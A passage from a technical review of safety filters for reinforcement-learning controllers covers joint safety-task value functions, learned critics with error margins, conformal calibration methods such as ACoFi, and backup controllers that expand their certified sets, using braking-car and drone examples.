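Final returns with a filter were at least as high as those of the baselines. In Goal, both filters did about as well as unfiltered SAC, while CPO was far behind and caught up only with much longer training. In Circle, the policy with the rollout check learned fastest and earned clearly higher returns than all the others. A filter cannot raise the best return achievable without it, so this advantage must come from easier learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removes unproductive exploration in Circle, where driving faster brings an untrained car closer to hitting the wall, whereas in Goal the shortest path often avoids obstacles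 anyway.

The experiment shows that these two filters were permissive enough for these two tasks. It doesn't show how close the policies came to the best safe return, which is unknown, or how the return falls as a filter becomes more conservative. The PS2-RL results are more informative about conservatism, since using a weaker backup in an otherwise identical method more than doubled the drone's tracking error. The violation counts also exclude the preparation, in which the fallback trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policies, and Oh and colleagues tried several margins for the value check, choosing 0.4 m in Goal and 0.1 m in Circle after comparing returns and violations.

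### Building safety into the value function

Rao and colleagues, who include Jaime Fernández Fisac, an author of the theorem, prefer not to separate safety from the task. They object that a filter around a policy that ignores safety intervenes abruptly near the boundary, and that a filter that projects actions also introduces action aliasing. They propose a joint value function that accounts for safety when ranking actions, so that the resulting policy needs no filter.

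The method uses two critics. Let π be the joint policy, which takes the action with the highest joint value Q, and let K be a large positive number that scales the distance to failure. Without disturbances, the safety critic Y satisfies

Y(s, a) = (1 − γ) K g(s) + γ min{ K g(s), Y(s′, π(s′)) }

This is the discounted safety equation from before, except that Y evaluates the joint policy instead of the safest one. The joint Bellman operator then updates Q to

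(1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), K g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Y(s, a) }

If the safety terms are larger than the task terms, both minima equal the task terms, and the expression simplifies to r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), the ordinary update for a discounted return. Otherwise, the safety terms cap the value. The full version also includes an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance at each step.

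Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. Let g be in metres and K be 1,000, and ignore the discount in Y. An action that leads 5 cm into the failure set has Y = −50, so its joint value is at most about −49. Safe actions never have a negative joint value because no reward is negative, so the policy prefers any safe action to this one. If an action keeps the car at least 20 cm from failure, Y is at least 200 and the cap has no effect. If the car comes as close as 5 cm, Y is 50. Two such actions with true returns of 60 and 90 then both have a joint value of about 50, and the policy may choose the worse one.

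A finite K therefore makes the joint policy conservative near the boundary, much as a margin would. In this example, the cap can distort the ranking wherever the predicted closest approach is less than about 10 cm, and doubling K halves that distance.

### Two learning speeds

The two critics depend on each other because Q determines the policy, Y evaluates that policy, and Y caps Q. Each update is a contraction while the other critic and the policy stay fixed, but the combined update may not be. A tiny change in Q can switch the preferred action from one that narrowly avoids a wall to one that hits it, which makes the correct value of Y jump.

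Rao and colleagues therefore let the safety critic learn faster. As training continues, the steps for Q become vanishingly small compared with those for Y, so the safety critic has time to catch up with each policy before the policy changes much. They prove that Q then converges to values whose policy is safe and earns the highest return that any safe policy can guarantee against the adversary. The main conditions are the following:

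- The numbers of states, actions and disturbances are finite, and the estimates stay bounded during learning.
- For every action that could leave the maximal safe set, some disturbance makes the safety critic clearly negative. The discount can violate this condition, since it can make an unsafe state look safe.
- K is at least (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)δ), where R_max is the highest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value that occurs under any policy that stays in the maximal safe set.
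- Learning ends up close to joint values whose policy is already safe.

The last condition leaves a considerable gap, because the proof shows that learning stays near such values once it reaches them, but not that it reaches them from an arbitrary start. The condition on K is also impossible to meet in most continuous systems, where the maximal safe set extends to a safety value of zero. Rao and colleagues show that a smaller K loses no more return than keeping a corresponding margin would, but only if some policy can keep that margin from every safe state. They don't claim safety during training, which would require a separate mechanism for safe exploration.

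### How the joint method compares with filters

Rao and colleagues first computed exact solutions for a mass on a line, using a grid of 60,379 states and nine accelerations. The mass must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward pulls it towards 1.2. They compared the joint policy with three filters that used exact safety values, each applied to a task policy computed without a filter. The table shows how far each return fell below the best achievable with safe actions. None of the policies violated the constraint.

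| Method | Mean shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: safe action that the task critic rates highest | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Filter: safe action closest to the proposed one | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Filter: switch to the safest action | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Joint policy, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint policy, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
| Joint policy, K = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |

Rao and colleagues call the filters' results near-optimal. The remaining shortfall comes from adding the filter after training. The last two filters in the table are perfect in the theorem's sense, so an optimal policy trained with either one in place would have no shortfall. The joint policy also reaches the optimum, but at half the value of K it does worse on average than any of the filters.

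Rao and colleagues tested the neural version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary that pushed the robot's body. In three tasks the robot only had to keep its balance, and in the other eight it also had to obey a speed limit. They trained each method with five seeds and tested it in 1,500 episodes per task. JointSAC averaged at most 0.03 time steps in violation per episode on any task, and its average rounded to zero in seven tasks. The safety filter's average also rounded to zero in seven tasks, though not the same seven, and reached 0.35 at worst.

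JointSAC earned a higher return than the filter in 10 of the 11 tasks, often by a lot. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it earned 2,870 to the filter's 973, and neither method had any violations. One method with a cost budget earned 3,963 there, but at a mean cost of 0.25.

Rao and colleagues describe their baseline as a filter around a policy that ignores safety, and these results are strong evidence against that design. The comparison doesn't include a task policy trained with the filter in place, so the results are weak evidence against filtering in general. FAITH did train its task policy with the filter in place, and it kept 97% of the unfiltered return on a humanoid.

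The neural method also departs from the theory. The safety critic's learning rate is fixed at only twice that of the joint critic. Rao and colleagues set K between 200 and 1,200, using the highest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. When they varied K from 200 to 2,000 on four tasks, returns generally rose with K, but training on Walker2d became unstable at high values.

A joint value function must also be relearned for every new task, because it combines safety with one particular reward. A filter can work with any number of task policies as long as the machine and the failure set stay the same. An operator who wants the smoother behaviour of the joint policy could still run that policy through a rollout check, which would catch some of the network's errors but would again require a model and a backup controller.

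## Whether a learned critic can run with a smaller margin and keep a guarantee

A filter with a safety critic blocks some safe actions because it needs a margin against the critic's errors. It can be less conservative than a filter with a fixed backup and still have a safety guarantee, but only if someone can show how large those errors are.

### A critic with a known error

Suppose a safety critic Q̂ is never wrong by more than ε:

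|Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state s and action a

Suppose also that the filter accepts an action only if Q̂(s, a) is at least ε. The true value of every accepted action is then at least zero, so the next state lies in the maximal safe set. When the filter rejects an action, a fallback policy (the learned counterpart of a backup controller) takes over. If the fallback achieves the safety value that the critic estimates, it also keeps the system in the maximal safe set. A system that starts in this set then never leaves it, so a margin of ε is enough.

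At 20 m/s, the safety value of the braking car is d − 25. If ε is 3 m, the critic's output is between d − 28 and d − 22. With a margin of 3 m, the filter starts braking when the output drops to 3. This happens 31 m from the wall if the critic underestimates the value by 3 m, and 25 m from the wall if it overestimates it by 3 m. The fixed backup starts braking 50 m from the wall.

The critic's filter brakes at most 2ε too early at any speed. At 20 m/s, the fixed backup brakes 25 m too early, so the critic's filter brakes later than the backup for any ε below 12.5 m. Below about 10 m/s, the fixed backup brakes less than 6 m too early and may brake later than the critic's filter.

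The condition on the fallback is easy to overlook. Learned filters usually fall back on the action to which the critic assigns the highest value. At 20 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second lowers the car's true safety value by 2 m, while full braking doesn't lower it at all. A critic with errors of up to 3 m can still assign coasting a higher value. The fallback then coasts, and it may coast again at the next step, losing another 2 m. In general, choosing actions by a critic with error ε can lose up to 2ε of true safety value at every step, and a margin of ε doesn't cover the accumulated loss.

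A designer can avoid this by training the critic to predict what the actual fallback achieves, instead of what the safest policy would achieve. A margin of ε is then enough with that fallback, but the filter has to intervene earlier if the fallback is weak. With a fallback that brakes at 4 m/s², the filter would again take over at least 50 m from the wall.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, show how to prove an error bound for a neural network. Their network estimates the safety value for a finite horizon that ends at time T. At time T the value should equal g, and ε₁ limits how far it may deviate. At earlier times the network should satisfy the differential equation of reachability, and ε₂ limits the error in that equation. A solver then searches the whole region of states and times, not just a sample, for a point that breaks either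 limit. If it finds one, training continues with extra data from around that point. Once the solver proves that no such point exists, the true value V satisfies

|V̂(t, s) − V(t, s)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

The second term grows with the horizon because ε₂ limits the error per unit of time. An ε₂ of 0.1 m/s adds 0.5 m over five seconds and 6 m over a minute. The bound also assumes the worst error along the whole path, so one badly fitted region loosens it everywhere. Solanki and colleagues therefore train the network to reduce its largest error as well as its average error.

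The method needs the equations of motion, and the solver's task is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. The published case study is a mass moved by a force. It has only two state variables, so engineers could compute V on a grid, although Solanki and colleagues point out that nobody has quantified the error of grid solutions either. The theorem bounds the value, but it doesn't establish that a fallback derived from the network achieves it.

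### Why engineers seldom know the error

For larger systems, a designer usually has only the training loss, which averages the error over sampled points. The margin depends on the worst error, which can be large in a few places even when the network is accurate almost everywhere.

A critic also learns little about states missing from its training data, and the filter leads the machine into such states. In one experiment in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), the critic learned from recordings of the unfiltered task policy. Once a filter intervened, the robot reached states missing from those recordings, and the critic's errors there became apparent.

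Discounting causes an error even in a perfectly trained critic. Suppose g stays at 10 until a failure that no policy can prevent, when it drops to −5 and stays there. The true safety value is −5 from the start. Let V_k be the solution of the discounted safety equation k steps before the failure. Then V₀ = −5, and for each earlier step

V_k = 10(1 − γ) + γV_{k−1}

The solution is

V_k = 10 − 15γᵏ

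This is positive when γᵏ is below 2/3. With γ = 0.95, the critic classifies the doomed state as safe when the failure is 8 or more steps away. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 41 steps, and with γ = 0.999 it is 406. If the controller takes ten steps a second, these critics give at most 0.7, 4 and 40.5 seconds of warning. A high discount factor may therefore be good enough for a robot that falls within a second or two of losing its balance, but it is less suitable for a ship that takes minutes to turn.

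The error in this example is 15(1 − γᵏ), which approaches 15 long before the failure. With a margin that large, the filter would refuse every state, because no state has a value above 10. With a smaller margin, it can still refuse the states shortly before the failure. To refuse every doomed state up to 50 steps before the failure, the margin must exceed 0.93 with γ = 0.99 but 8.85 with γ = 0.95. With a margin above 8.85, the filter would also refuse safe states in which g never rises above 8.

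### Pessimistic critics and ensembles

The simplest precaution is to bias the critic's output downwards. A designer can train several critics from different random starting points and use the lowest output, or average the lowest few, as Ju and colleagues did. If each of five critics had a 10% chance of overrating a dangerous action and their errors were independent, all five would overrate it in only one case in 100,000.

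However, critics that learn from the same recordings tend to be wrong about the same states, and their disagreement can't reveal an error they all share. Five perfectly trained critics with γ = 0.95 would all classify the doomed state in the example as safe 8 steps before the failure. Pessimism often helps in practice, but it doesn't give a guarantee by itself. Zhang and colleagues mention ensembles only as a way to make their critic more accurate.

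Huriot and colleagues describe a related method, UNISafe, which guards against unfamiliar states. It adds everything above a threshold of model uncertainty to the failure set, then learns a safety value for the enlarged set. They object that this can keep a robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe.

### Testing the fallback from sampled states

A designer with a simulator can choose the margin without knowing ε. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, by Lin and Bansal (2022), defines the margin as the highest learned value of any state from which the fallback fails, so the fallback succeeds from every state with a higher learned value. Their later paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), builds on this definition.

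This margin covers approximation errors, discounting and a weak fallback together, because it depends only on what happens when the fallback runs. It can also be much smaller than ε, because the only errors that count are those that make a state look safe when the fallback would fail from it. A critic that underestimates the value of a safe state by 10 m makes the filter more conservative but doesn't raise the margin.

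Suppose the car never exceeds 20 m/s, the critic overestimates the safety value by 3 m everywhere, and the learned fallback brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 8. At 20 m/s, the fallback needs 28.6 m to stop, and at that distance the critic outputs 28.6 − 25 + 3 = 6.6 m. No failing state at a lower speed has a higher learned value, so the margin is 6.6 m. With this margin, a car going 20 m/s starts braking 28.6 m from the wall, exactly the distance the fallback needs. At 10 m/s, the filter brakes 9.8 m from the wall, although the fallback needs only 7.1 m, because one margin has to cover every speed.

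Nobody can simulate every state, so Lin and Bansal draw N states at random from those that the filter would accept. They simulate the fallback from each one and count the failures k. They then look for a failure share p for which so few failures would be very unlikely:

Σ from i = 0 to k of (N choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N samples if the fallback fails from exactly a fraction p of the accepted states. If the true fraction were larger, seeing k or fewer failures would be even less likely. The designer can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that the true fraction is at most p.

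If no sample fails, the condition is (1 − p)^N ≤ β. About 3,000 simulations without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of the accepted states are unsafe. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires about 36,800 simulations for the same bound. With β this small, a designer can try a thousand margins from a list fixed in advance and still have almost complete confidence in every result.

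The earlier version of the method accepted only sets in which no sample failed, so a single outlier could raise the margin a lot. Lin and Bansal tested the newer version on a system with nine state variables in which three vehicles must avoid each other. When they allowed a few failures, the assured safety level fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, and the volume of the accepted set rose from 0.56 to 0.81. The filter would accept about 45% more states, but the bound on the share of unsafe ones would be 26 times as high.

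That share applies to states drawn at random from the set. A machine whose task policy drives it towards its limits spends much of its time near the edge of the set, where the critic's mistakes are most likely to matter. If 0.026% of the states were unsafe and all of them lay in an outer layer making up 1% of the set, 2.6% of the states in that layer would be unsafe.

The simulator also has to be accurate. If it is, and there is time to run it during operation, the filter can test the fallback from the one state it needs to check, as PS2-RL does with its learned backup, and doesn't need a margin for the critic's errors. The sampled test is useful when simulating during operation would take too long, because after the test the filter only has to evaluate a network.

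### Better critics with smaller margins

Lin and Bansal also prove that their sampling test is equivalent to split conformal prediction, a standard statistical method for setting error limits from held-out examples. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) uses the conformal version to compare critics, with at most 0.1% of the accepted states unsafe and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

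Feng and colleagues train their critic on the differential equation of reachability and on approximate safety values, which they obtain by simulating many random action sequences from a state and keeping the best one. In a final stage, they penalize the critic 100 times more heavily for classifying an unsafe state as safe.

The first test used a drone that moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The exact safe set covers 26.2% of the states, and 24.6% passed verification with the new critic, which had a mean squared error of 0.009. A critic trained only on the approximate values, about 10 million of them, had an error of 0.41, and none of its safe set passed. An average error that looks moderate can therefore leave a filter with no usable margin.

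The seven-variable model of a small racing car is harder. The car must stay on a track whose map measures 62.5 by 50 units. With the new critic, a margin of 0.12 was enough, and the verified set covered 76% of the states. Two of the other critics again had no verified set. This is the most direct evidence that a learned critic can run with a small margin, but the test simulated the fallback for only one second. Feng and colleagues note, however, that safety values usually settle within a short horizon.

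They also used the critic in a filter for a task policy that, on its own, left the track in every run, after 36 m on average. With the filter, the car completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision. This result alone is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 10% per run. The method doesn't yet account for disturbances or errors in the car model.

### The conformal threshold rule

Conformal calibration can also set the margin from recorded data. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, combine this calibration with a backup controller. They call an action a hazard if the backup can't recover the system afterwards. The filter computes a danger score for each proposed action and blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold τ.

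To find τ, the designer collects n hazards that played no part in training the score. For a permitted miss rate δ, let

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down

The threshold τ is the k-th smallest of the n scores. With 598 hazards and a miss rate of 2%, k is 11, so the filter would have accepted the ten lowest-scoring hazards in the calibration data.

The proof requires the new hazard's score and the n calibration scores to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. This holds if all the hazards come independently from the same distribution. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score must then be among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. Since each rank is equally likely,

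P(accepted, given that the action is a hazard) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ δ

In the example, the bound is 11/599, or 1.8%. The rule requires k to be at least 1, so bounding the miss rate at 2% requires at least 49 calibration hazards, and bounding it at 0.1% requires at least 999.

A safety critic's output can serve as the score if the designer reverses its sign. The margin is then the k-th highest critic output among the calibration hazards. Lin and Bansal's original margin is the highest output of any failing state, while the conformal rule excludes the k − 1 highest outputs and allows a miss rate of up to δ.

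The miss rate becomes a bound on the whole filter if the backup is invariant, meaning that once the system is in the recoverable set, the backup never takes it out.

1. If the filter refuses the proposed action, the backup acts and the system stays in the set.
2. If the filter accepts an action that is not a hazard, the system stays in the set by definition.
3. The system can therefore leave the set only if the action is a hazard and the filter accepts it.

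The probability of leaving the set in one step is the probability that the proposal is a hazard times the probability that the filter accepts a hazard, so it is at most δ. If one proposal in five is a hazard and δ is 2%, the probability of leaving is at most 0.4%. If the fallback is learned and isn't provably invariant, step 1 fails, and the bound no longer covers the states in which the filter rejects the proposal.

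Calibration determines the filter's miss rate but doesn't improve the critic's scores, which affect how many safe actions the filter refuses. With random scores, a calibrated filter would still accept only about 2% of hazards, but it would also accept only about 2% of safe actions. Even with useful scores, stricter levels make the filter refuse many more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered δ from 20% to 0.2% in a maze experiment, a classifier that knew the exact state went from refusing 5% of safe actions to refusing 60%.

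### The limits of a one-step bound

A task policy that keeps pushing towards an obstacle can propose one hazard after another. With a miss rate of 2%, the probability that the filter accepts at least one of 50 independent hazards is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

At ten proposals a second, fifty proposals take five seconds. To keep the total chance of a miss below 1% over that time, the miss rate for each hazard would have to be about 0.02%, and the calibration would need about 5,000 hazards. Successive proposals are not independent in practice. If the filter either recognizes an obstacle every time or misses it every time, the total stays at 2%. In the worst case, no encounter contains more than one miss, and the total can reach 100% without violating the theorem.

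The 2% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For continuous scores and 598 independent hazards, about 35% of calibration sets produce a filter whose true miss rate is above 2%. To be 95% confident that a particular set's filter misses no more than 2%, a designer can use the same binomial sum as in Lin and Bansal's test. The sum selects the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th, which makes the filter somewhat more conservative.

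Exchangeability is harder to ensure. Mootz and colleagues calibrate on hazards from random actions and leave the extension to a planner's proposals for future work. Suppose that 90% of the random hazards are obvious and the filter refuses them all, while the other 10% are narrow misjudgements, of which it accepts 20%. The overall miss rate is then 2%. A competent planner rarely proposes an obvious crash, so most of its hazards may be narrow misjudgements, and the filter would accept up to 20% of them, which could not be detected from the calibration data. Training the task policy with the filter in place can make the mismatch worse, because the policy may learn to choose hazardous actions that the filter accepts if they earn more reward.

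The designer can instead collect calibration hazards from the planner itself, preferably in a simulator. The results then apply to that planner with that filter, so a new task policy requires a new calibration. A fixed backup with a valid rollout check avoids this, because its proof covers any action the planner proposes.

### Verifying several steps at once

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, by Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), calibrates on trajectories of the policy that will run and bounds the probability of a failure at any of K steps. It learns a model of the machine rather than a critic, and measures how far the model's predictions were from the true states in 1,000 calibration trajectories. From these errors it derives a radius for each step, so that with probability 1 − α the true trajectory stays within the radius of the prediction at every step.

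To verify the policy, Ma and colleagues draw N new starting states and predict the next K steps from each. A start passes if the whole region around the predicted path avoids the failure set. If a share x of the starts passes, their theorem states that

P(K safe steps) ≥ (x − √(ln(2/κ)/(2N)))(1 − α)(1 − κ)

The square root allows for an unrepresentative sample of starts, and κ is the probability that this allowance is too small. With the paper's settings of α = 10%, κ = 5% and N = 2,000, the square root is about 0.03. Even if every start passes, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. A stronger guarantee requires a smaller α, which widens the region around each predicted path and makes that region more likely to touch the failure set.

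The theorem also assumes that 1 − α coverage holds from every starting state, but ordinary conformal calibration guarantees it only on average over starting states. In that case, the safe bound is the pass rate minus α, rather than the pass rate times 1 − α. The two bounds are close when nearly all starts pass and further apart when few do.

The dynamics can be unknown and random, but the policy must observe the full state. Ma and colleagues also train the policy to pass the test for longer horizons. On a cart that balances a pole, their policy's verified safety stayed high for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In two drone tasks, two of the comparison methods did about as well, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

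An operator could apply the same test to a task policy together with its filter, as long as both stay fixed. The test would then evaluate their joint behaviour over a few seconds, whatever margin the filter uses, but it would give no guarantee after step K.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Huriot and colleagues give up exchangeability altogether. Their method, adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi), compares the critic's predictions with what happens next and changes the margin accordingly. At each step it does the following:

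1. After an action, it observes the next state and computes y, the value that the critic should have predicted according to the discounted safety equation.
2. It records the overestimate, max{Q̂(s, a) − y, 0}.
3. It chooses a number q that is at least as large as a share 1 − α_t of all the recorded overestimates.
4. It accepts the next action of the task policy only if Q̂ ≥ q + γc + (1 − γ)g, where c is a small fixed threshold. Otherwise the learned fallback acts.

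The tolerance α_t changes with the method's own errors. Let e be 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the q in force at the time and 0 if it didn't. With a target rate α and a learning rate λ,

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − e)

Huriot and colleagues use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 in one experiment. Each error then lowers the tolerance by 0.04, and each correct prediction raises the tolerance by 0.01. Lowering the tolerance tends to raise q. The tolerance stays level only if there are four correct predictions for every error, so the error rate settles at 20%. After many errors, the tolerance becomes so low that q is infinite, and the filter switches to the fallback.

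The theorem holds for any sequence of states, even if the machine has changed since training. In the long run, the next learned value falls below its predicted lower bound in at most a fraction α of steps. If α_t starts at 0.2, the guaranteed upper limit on that fraction after 1,000 steps is 21.7%. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they don't certify the fallback.

The guarantee also concerns the learned value V̂, not actual failures. ACoFi measures how far the critic departs from its own discounted equation, so it can't detect an error that satisfies the equation. The value of the doomed state in the discounting example satisfies it exactly, so every recorded overestimate would be zero and q would stay at zero until the failure.

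The experiments used camera images. In the first, a simulated car steered past two obstacles towards a goal, and Huriot and colleagues disturbed its speed and steering in ways that were not part of the critic's training. When both disturbances were active, the learned value fell below 0.1 in 3.4 of about 600 steps with a fixed threshold and in 2.4 with ACoFi. Without disturbances, the numbers were 1.2 and zero, but ACoFi used the fallback more than twice as often.

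The second experiment was a harder navigation task in Safety Gymnasium, with 1,000 steps per run. The table shows averages over 25 runs.

| Controller | Steps with a negative learned value | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
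| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.2, ACoFi had about a quarter as many negative steps as the fixed threshold and reached about as many goals. This suggests that it intervened at better moments, since both filters used the fallback about equally often. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the robot reached by about 80% or more. The safety measure is the critic's own output, so the table doesn't show how many collisions the method prevented. The comparison includes only one fixed threshold per task, chosen to balance safety against goals reached.

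### Guarantees and margins compared

The methods differ in what they require and in how they set the margin. Every method except the pessimistic ensemble has some kind of guarantee, and only conformal reachability works without a critic.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-checked critic (Solanki and colleagues) | Known equations of motion, and a system small enough for the solver | The learned value is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true one | The margin equals the error bound and grows with the horizon |
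| Pessimistic ensemble | The critics don't share the same errors | None | Lower outputs act like a larger margin, mostly where the critics disagree |
| Sampled simulations (Lin and Bansal) | An accurate simulator, and states drawn like the samples | With confidence 1 − β, the fallback fails from at most a share p of the accepted states within the horizon | The more accurate the critic and the stronger the fallback, the smaller the margin |
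| Conformal threshold (Mootz and colleagues) | An invariant backup, and new hazards exchangeable with the calibration hazards | The system leaves the recoverable set in one step with probability at most δ | The margin is the k-th highest critic output among the calibration hazards |
| Conformal reachability (Ma and colleagues) | A fixed policy, full knowledge of the state, and starts from the same distribution | A lower bound on the probability of K safe steps | The radius around the predicted path replaces the margin |
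| ACoFi (Huriot and colleagues) | The filter can check each prediction one step later | In the long run, at most a share α of the predicted bounds on the learned value fail | The margin tends to grow after errors and shrink after correct predictions |

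## Updating the backup or the critic during training and operation

A filter could start out strict and become less so as the machine gathers experience. This is difficult to do without any failures, because a strict filter keeps the machine out of the states that would show the filter is stricter than necessary.

Suppose a safety critic outputs d − 40 for the braking car at 20 m/s, while the true safety value is d − 25. Without a margin, the filter brakes 40 m from the wall. The car never gets closer at 20 m/s, so the recordings contain no evidence that it could do so safely. Training corrects the opposite error, but only after a crash. If the critic outputs d − 15, the filter brakes at 15 m, the car hits the wall at about 13 m/s, and training on the recording lowers the estimate.

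The filter's interventions provide some indirect evidence. If a car brakes fully 40 m from the wall and stops 15 m short of it, a critic that learns from recorded distances can raise its output accordingly. This works less well if the only signal is whether the car crashed, because a stop with 15 m to spare then looks the same as one with 5 cm.

Fitting a model of the machine makes better use of the same recording. For example, one hard stop shows how strong a car's brakes are, and the model can then predict stops from distances and speeds the car has never tried. The updates with the strongest guarantees all rely on a model.

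### What an update must preserve

The invariance proof for a recoverable set assumes that the backup doesn't change while the system depends on it. Suppose a learned backup brakes at 7 m/s² and needs 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter has let the car reach a point 30 m from a wall at that speed. If a training update now weakens the braking to 5 m/s², the backup needs 40 m, and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. This can happen even if the update improves the backup in most other states.

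An update preserves the guarantee if the old certified set and its controller remain available, and the filter adds a state only after a check shows that some fixed controller can take the system from that state into the old set without a failure. The old controller can then keep the system there. A record of safe trips can't replace the check because it covers only the states and conditions of those trips.

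### Training a backup beside fixed ones

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) trains a neural backup while conventional backups guarantee safety. Its method, RLBUS, starts with several small base sets, each with its own certified controller. The neural backup uses the certified controller inside a base set, the network far outside it, and a smooth blend of the two in between. PS2-RL has a similar structure but freezes the network before training the task policy, whereas RLBUS can train both at the same time.

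At each step, the filter simulates every backup for T seconds and gives each simulated path a score:

score = min{ lowest g along the path, h at the end of the path }

A state counts as safe if the best score is at least zero, because one successful backup is enough, as in a policy library. If the network is still useless, its path gets a negative score and the filter uses the fixed backups. Rabiee and Safari prove that, if the model is exact, the system therefore stays safe however poor the network is.

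The algorithm also trains on the simulated paths, which the filter has to compute anyway. It stores them in the replay buffer, with each path's score as the reward for every step on that path. The network can therefore learn from crashes that happen only in simulation. The task policy determines where the filter runs these simulations, so the backup improves mainly in the regions the task policy steers toward.

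The algorithm updates the network only between episodes, which avoids the crash in the example above. If every episode starts in a state from which a fixed backup succeeds, that starting state remains safe after any update. A machine that runs without resets would have to return to such a state before each update, or keep the old network until the new one passes the check. A bad update can shrink the part of the safe set that depends on the network, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set grows steadily.

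Rabiee and Safari also derive a margin for the gaps between simulated points. It is half the time between points, times the highest speed of the state, times the rate at which g can change with the state. For a car at 20 m/s with points 0.1 seconds apart, this is about 1 m. They compute the derivatives for the quadratic program with a method that solves 2n differential equations for n state variables, instead of n + n². A drone with ten state variables would need 20 equations instead of 110.

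The RLBUS experiment used a simulated pendulum with two fixed backups, one for the upright position and one for the horizontal. The reward was highest when the pendulum rested at 0.8 radians, about halfway between the two. The motor could hold the pendulum there because its maximum torque was 1.5 times the maximum gravitational torque. But neither fixed backup could bring the pendulum from there into its base set within the simulated time, so the filter with only fixed backups excluded this position. After 100 episodes, the neural backup's recoverable set included it.

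Training without a filter caused several violations, while training with either filter caused none. The task policy earned a higher return with RLBUS than with the fixed backups alone. This is direct evidence that a filter can become less conservative without allowing violations, though the test used a system with only two state variables and a perfect model.

### Storing simulated backup paths

A filter can also expand its certified set without changing the backup. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* does this by storing regions from which the backup provably reaches the base set. A later rollout can then end in a stored region instead of the base set.

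With the gentle backup and a 3-second rollout, the braking car's filter rejects any speed above 12 m/s. From 20 m/s, the simulated car is still moving at 8 m/s when the rollout ends. If the filter has already stored states at 8 m/s from which the backup stops the car safely, it can accept 20 m/s without a longer rollout.

The method covers each new stretch of a simulated backup path with a chain of overlapping balls in state space, which it calls a link. The filter accepts a link only if

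- no ball contains a failure state,
- the backup takes every state in a ball into the next ball within a set time,
- the backup can't leave the chain on the way,
- the last ball lies inside the base set or an older ball.

The third condition requires each ball to be large enough compared with the one before it. If R is the radius of one ball, the radius of the next must satisfy

R_next² ≥ (1 + 2μΔ)R² + D² + 2RE

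Here Δ is the time between the two centres and D is the distance between them. E measures how far the path between them departs from straight motion at constant speed. μ is an upper bound on how fast neighbouring backup paths spread apart, and is negative where they converge. If the paths are straight and parallel, μ and E are zero. The radius of a chain that starts at 1 and covers a distance of 1 in ten equal steps then has to grow to √1.1, or about 1.05.

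Where paths spread apart, the balls have to grow much faster. The last ball still has to fit inside the region it leads to, so the first has to be small. In the construction the paper uses to prove that links exist, a spreading rate of 0.5 per second over a 5-second path makes the first ball's radius 3% of the last one's. The stored region may then be too thin to help much.

New links never alter old ones, so the certified region can only grow. To decide where to add links, the filter regularly simulates the task controller for the next T seconds, then simulates the backup from points along that path. If a rollout ends outside the certified region, the filter continues the simulation until the path enters the region, then tries to cover the uncertified stretch. The paths come from the model, so the expansion needs no real trials, but it can't correct errors in the model.

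In the paper's example, a simulated drone starts at 11 m and has to descend to 0 m inside a slot 1 m wide. Its backup controller flies it up to 12 m and hovers there. With a 5-second rollout and no memory, the filter stopped the drone at 8.64 m. With memory, three additions to the memory lowered the minimum height allowed for a drone at rest to 5.33 m, then 2.36 m, then −0.49 m, and the drone reached its goal.

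A filter without memory also reached the goal when its rollout lasted 10 seconds. The longer rollout raised the median time to compute it from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds. In the filter with memory, the 6,229 stored balls added at most 0.5 milliseconds to the other calculations. Memory therefore saved less than a millisecond per step, not counting the search for new links. Memory would matter more on a machine where long rollouts are too slow to compute.

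Like a longer rollout, memory can't shorten the 50 m that the braking car's gentle backup needs to stop from 20 m/s.

### Learning the machine's parameters

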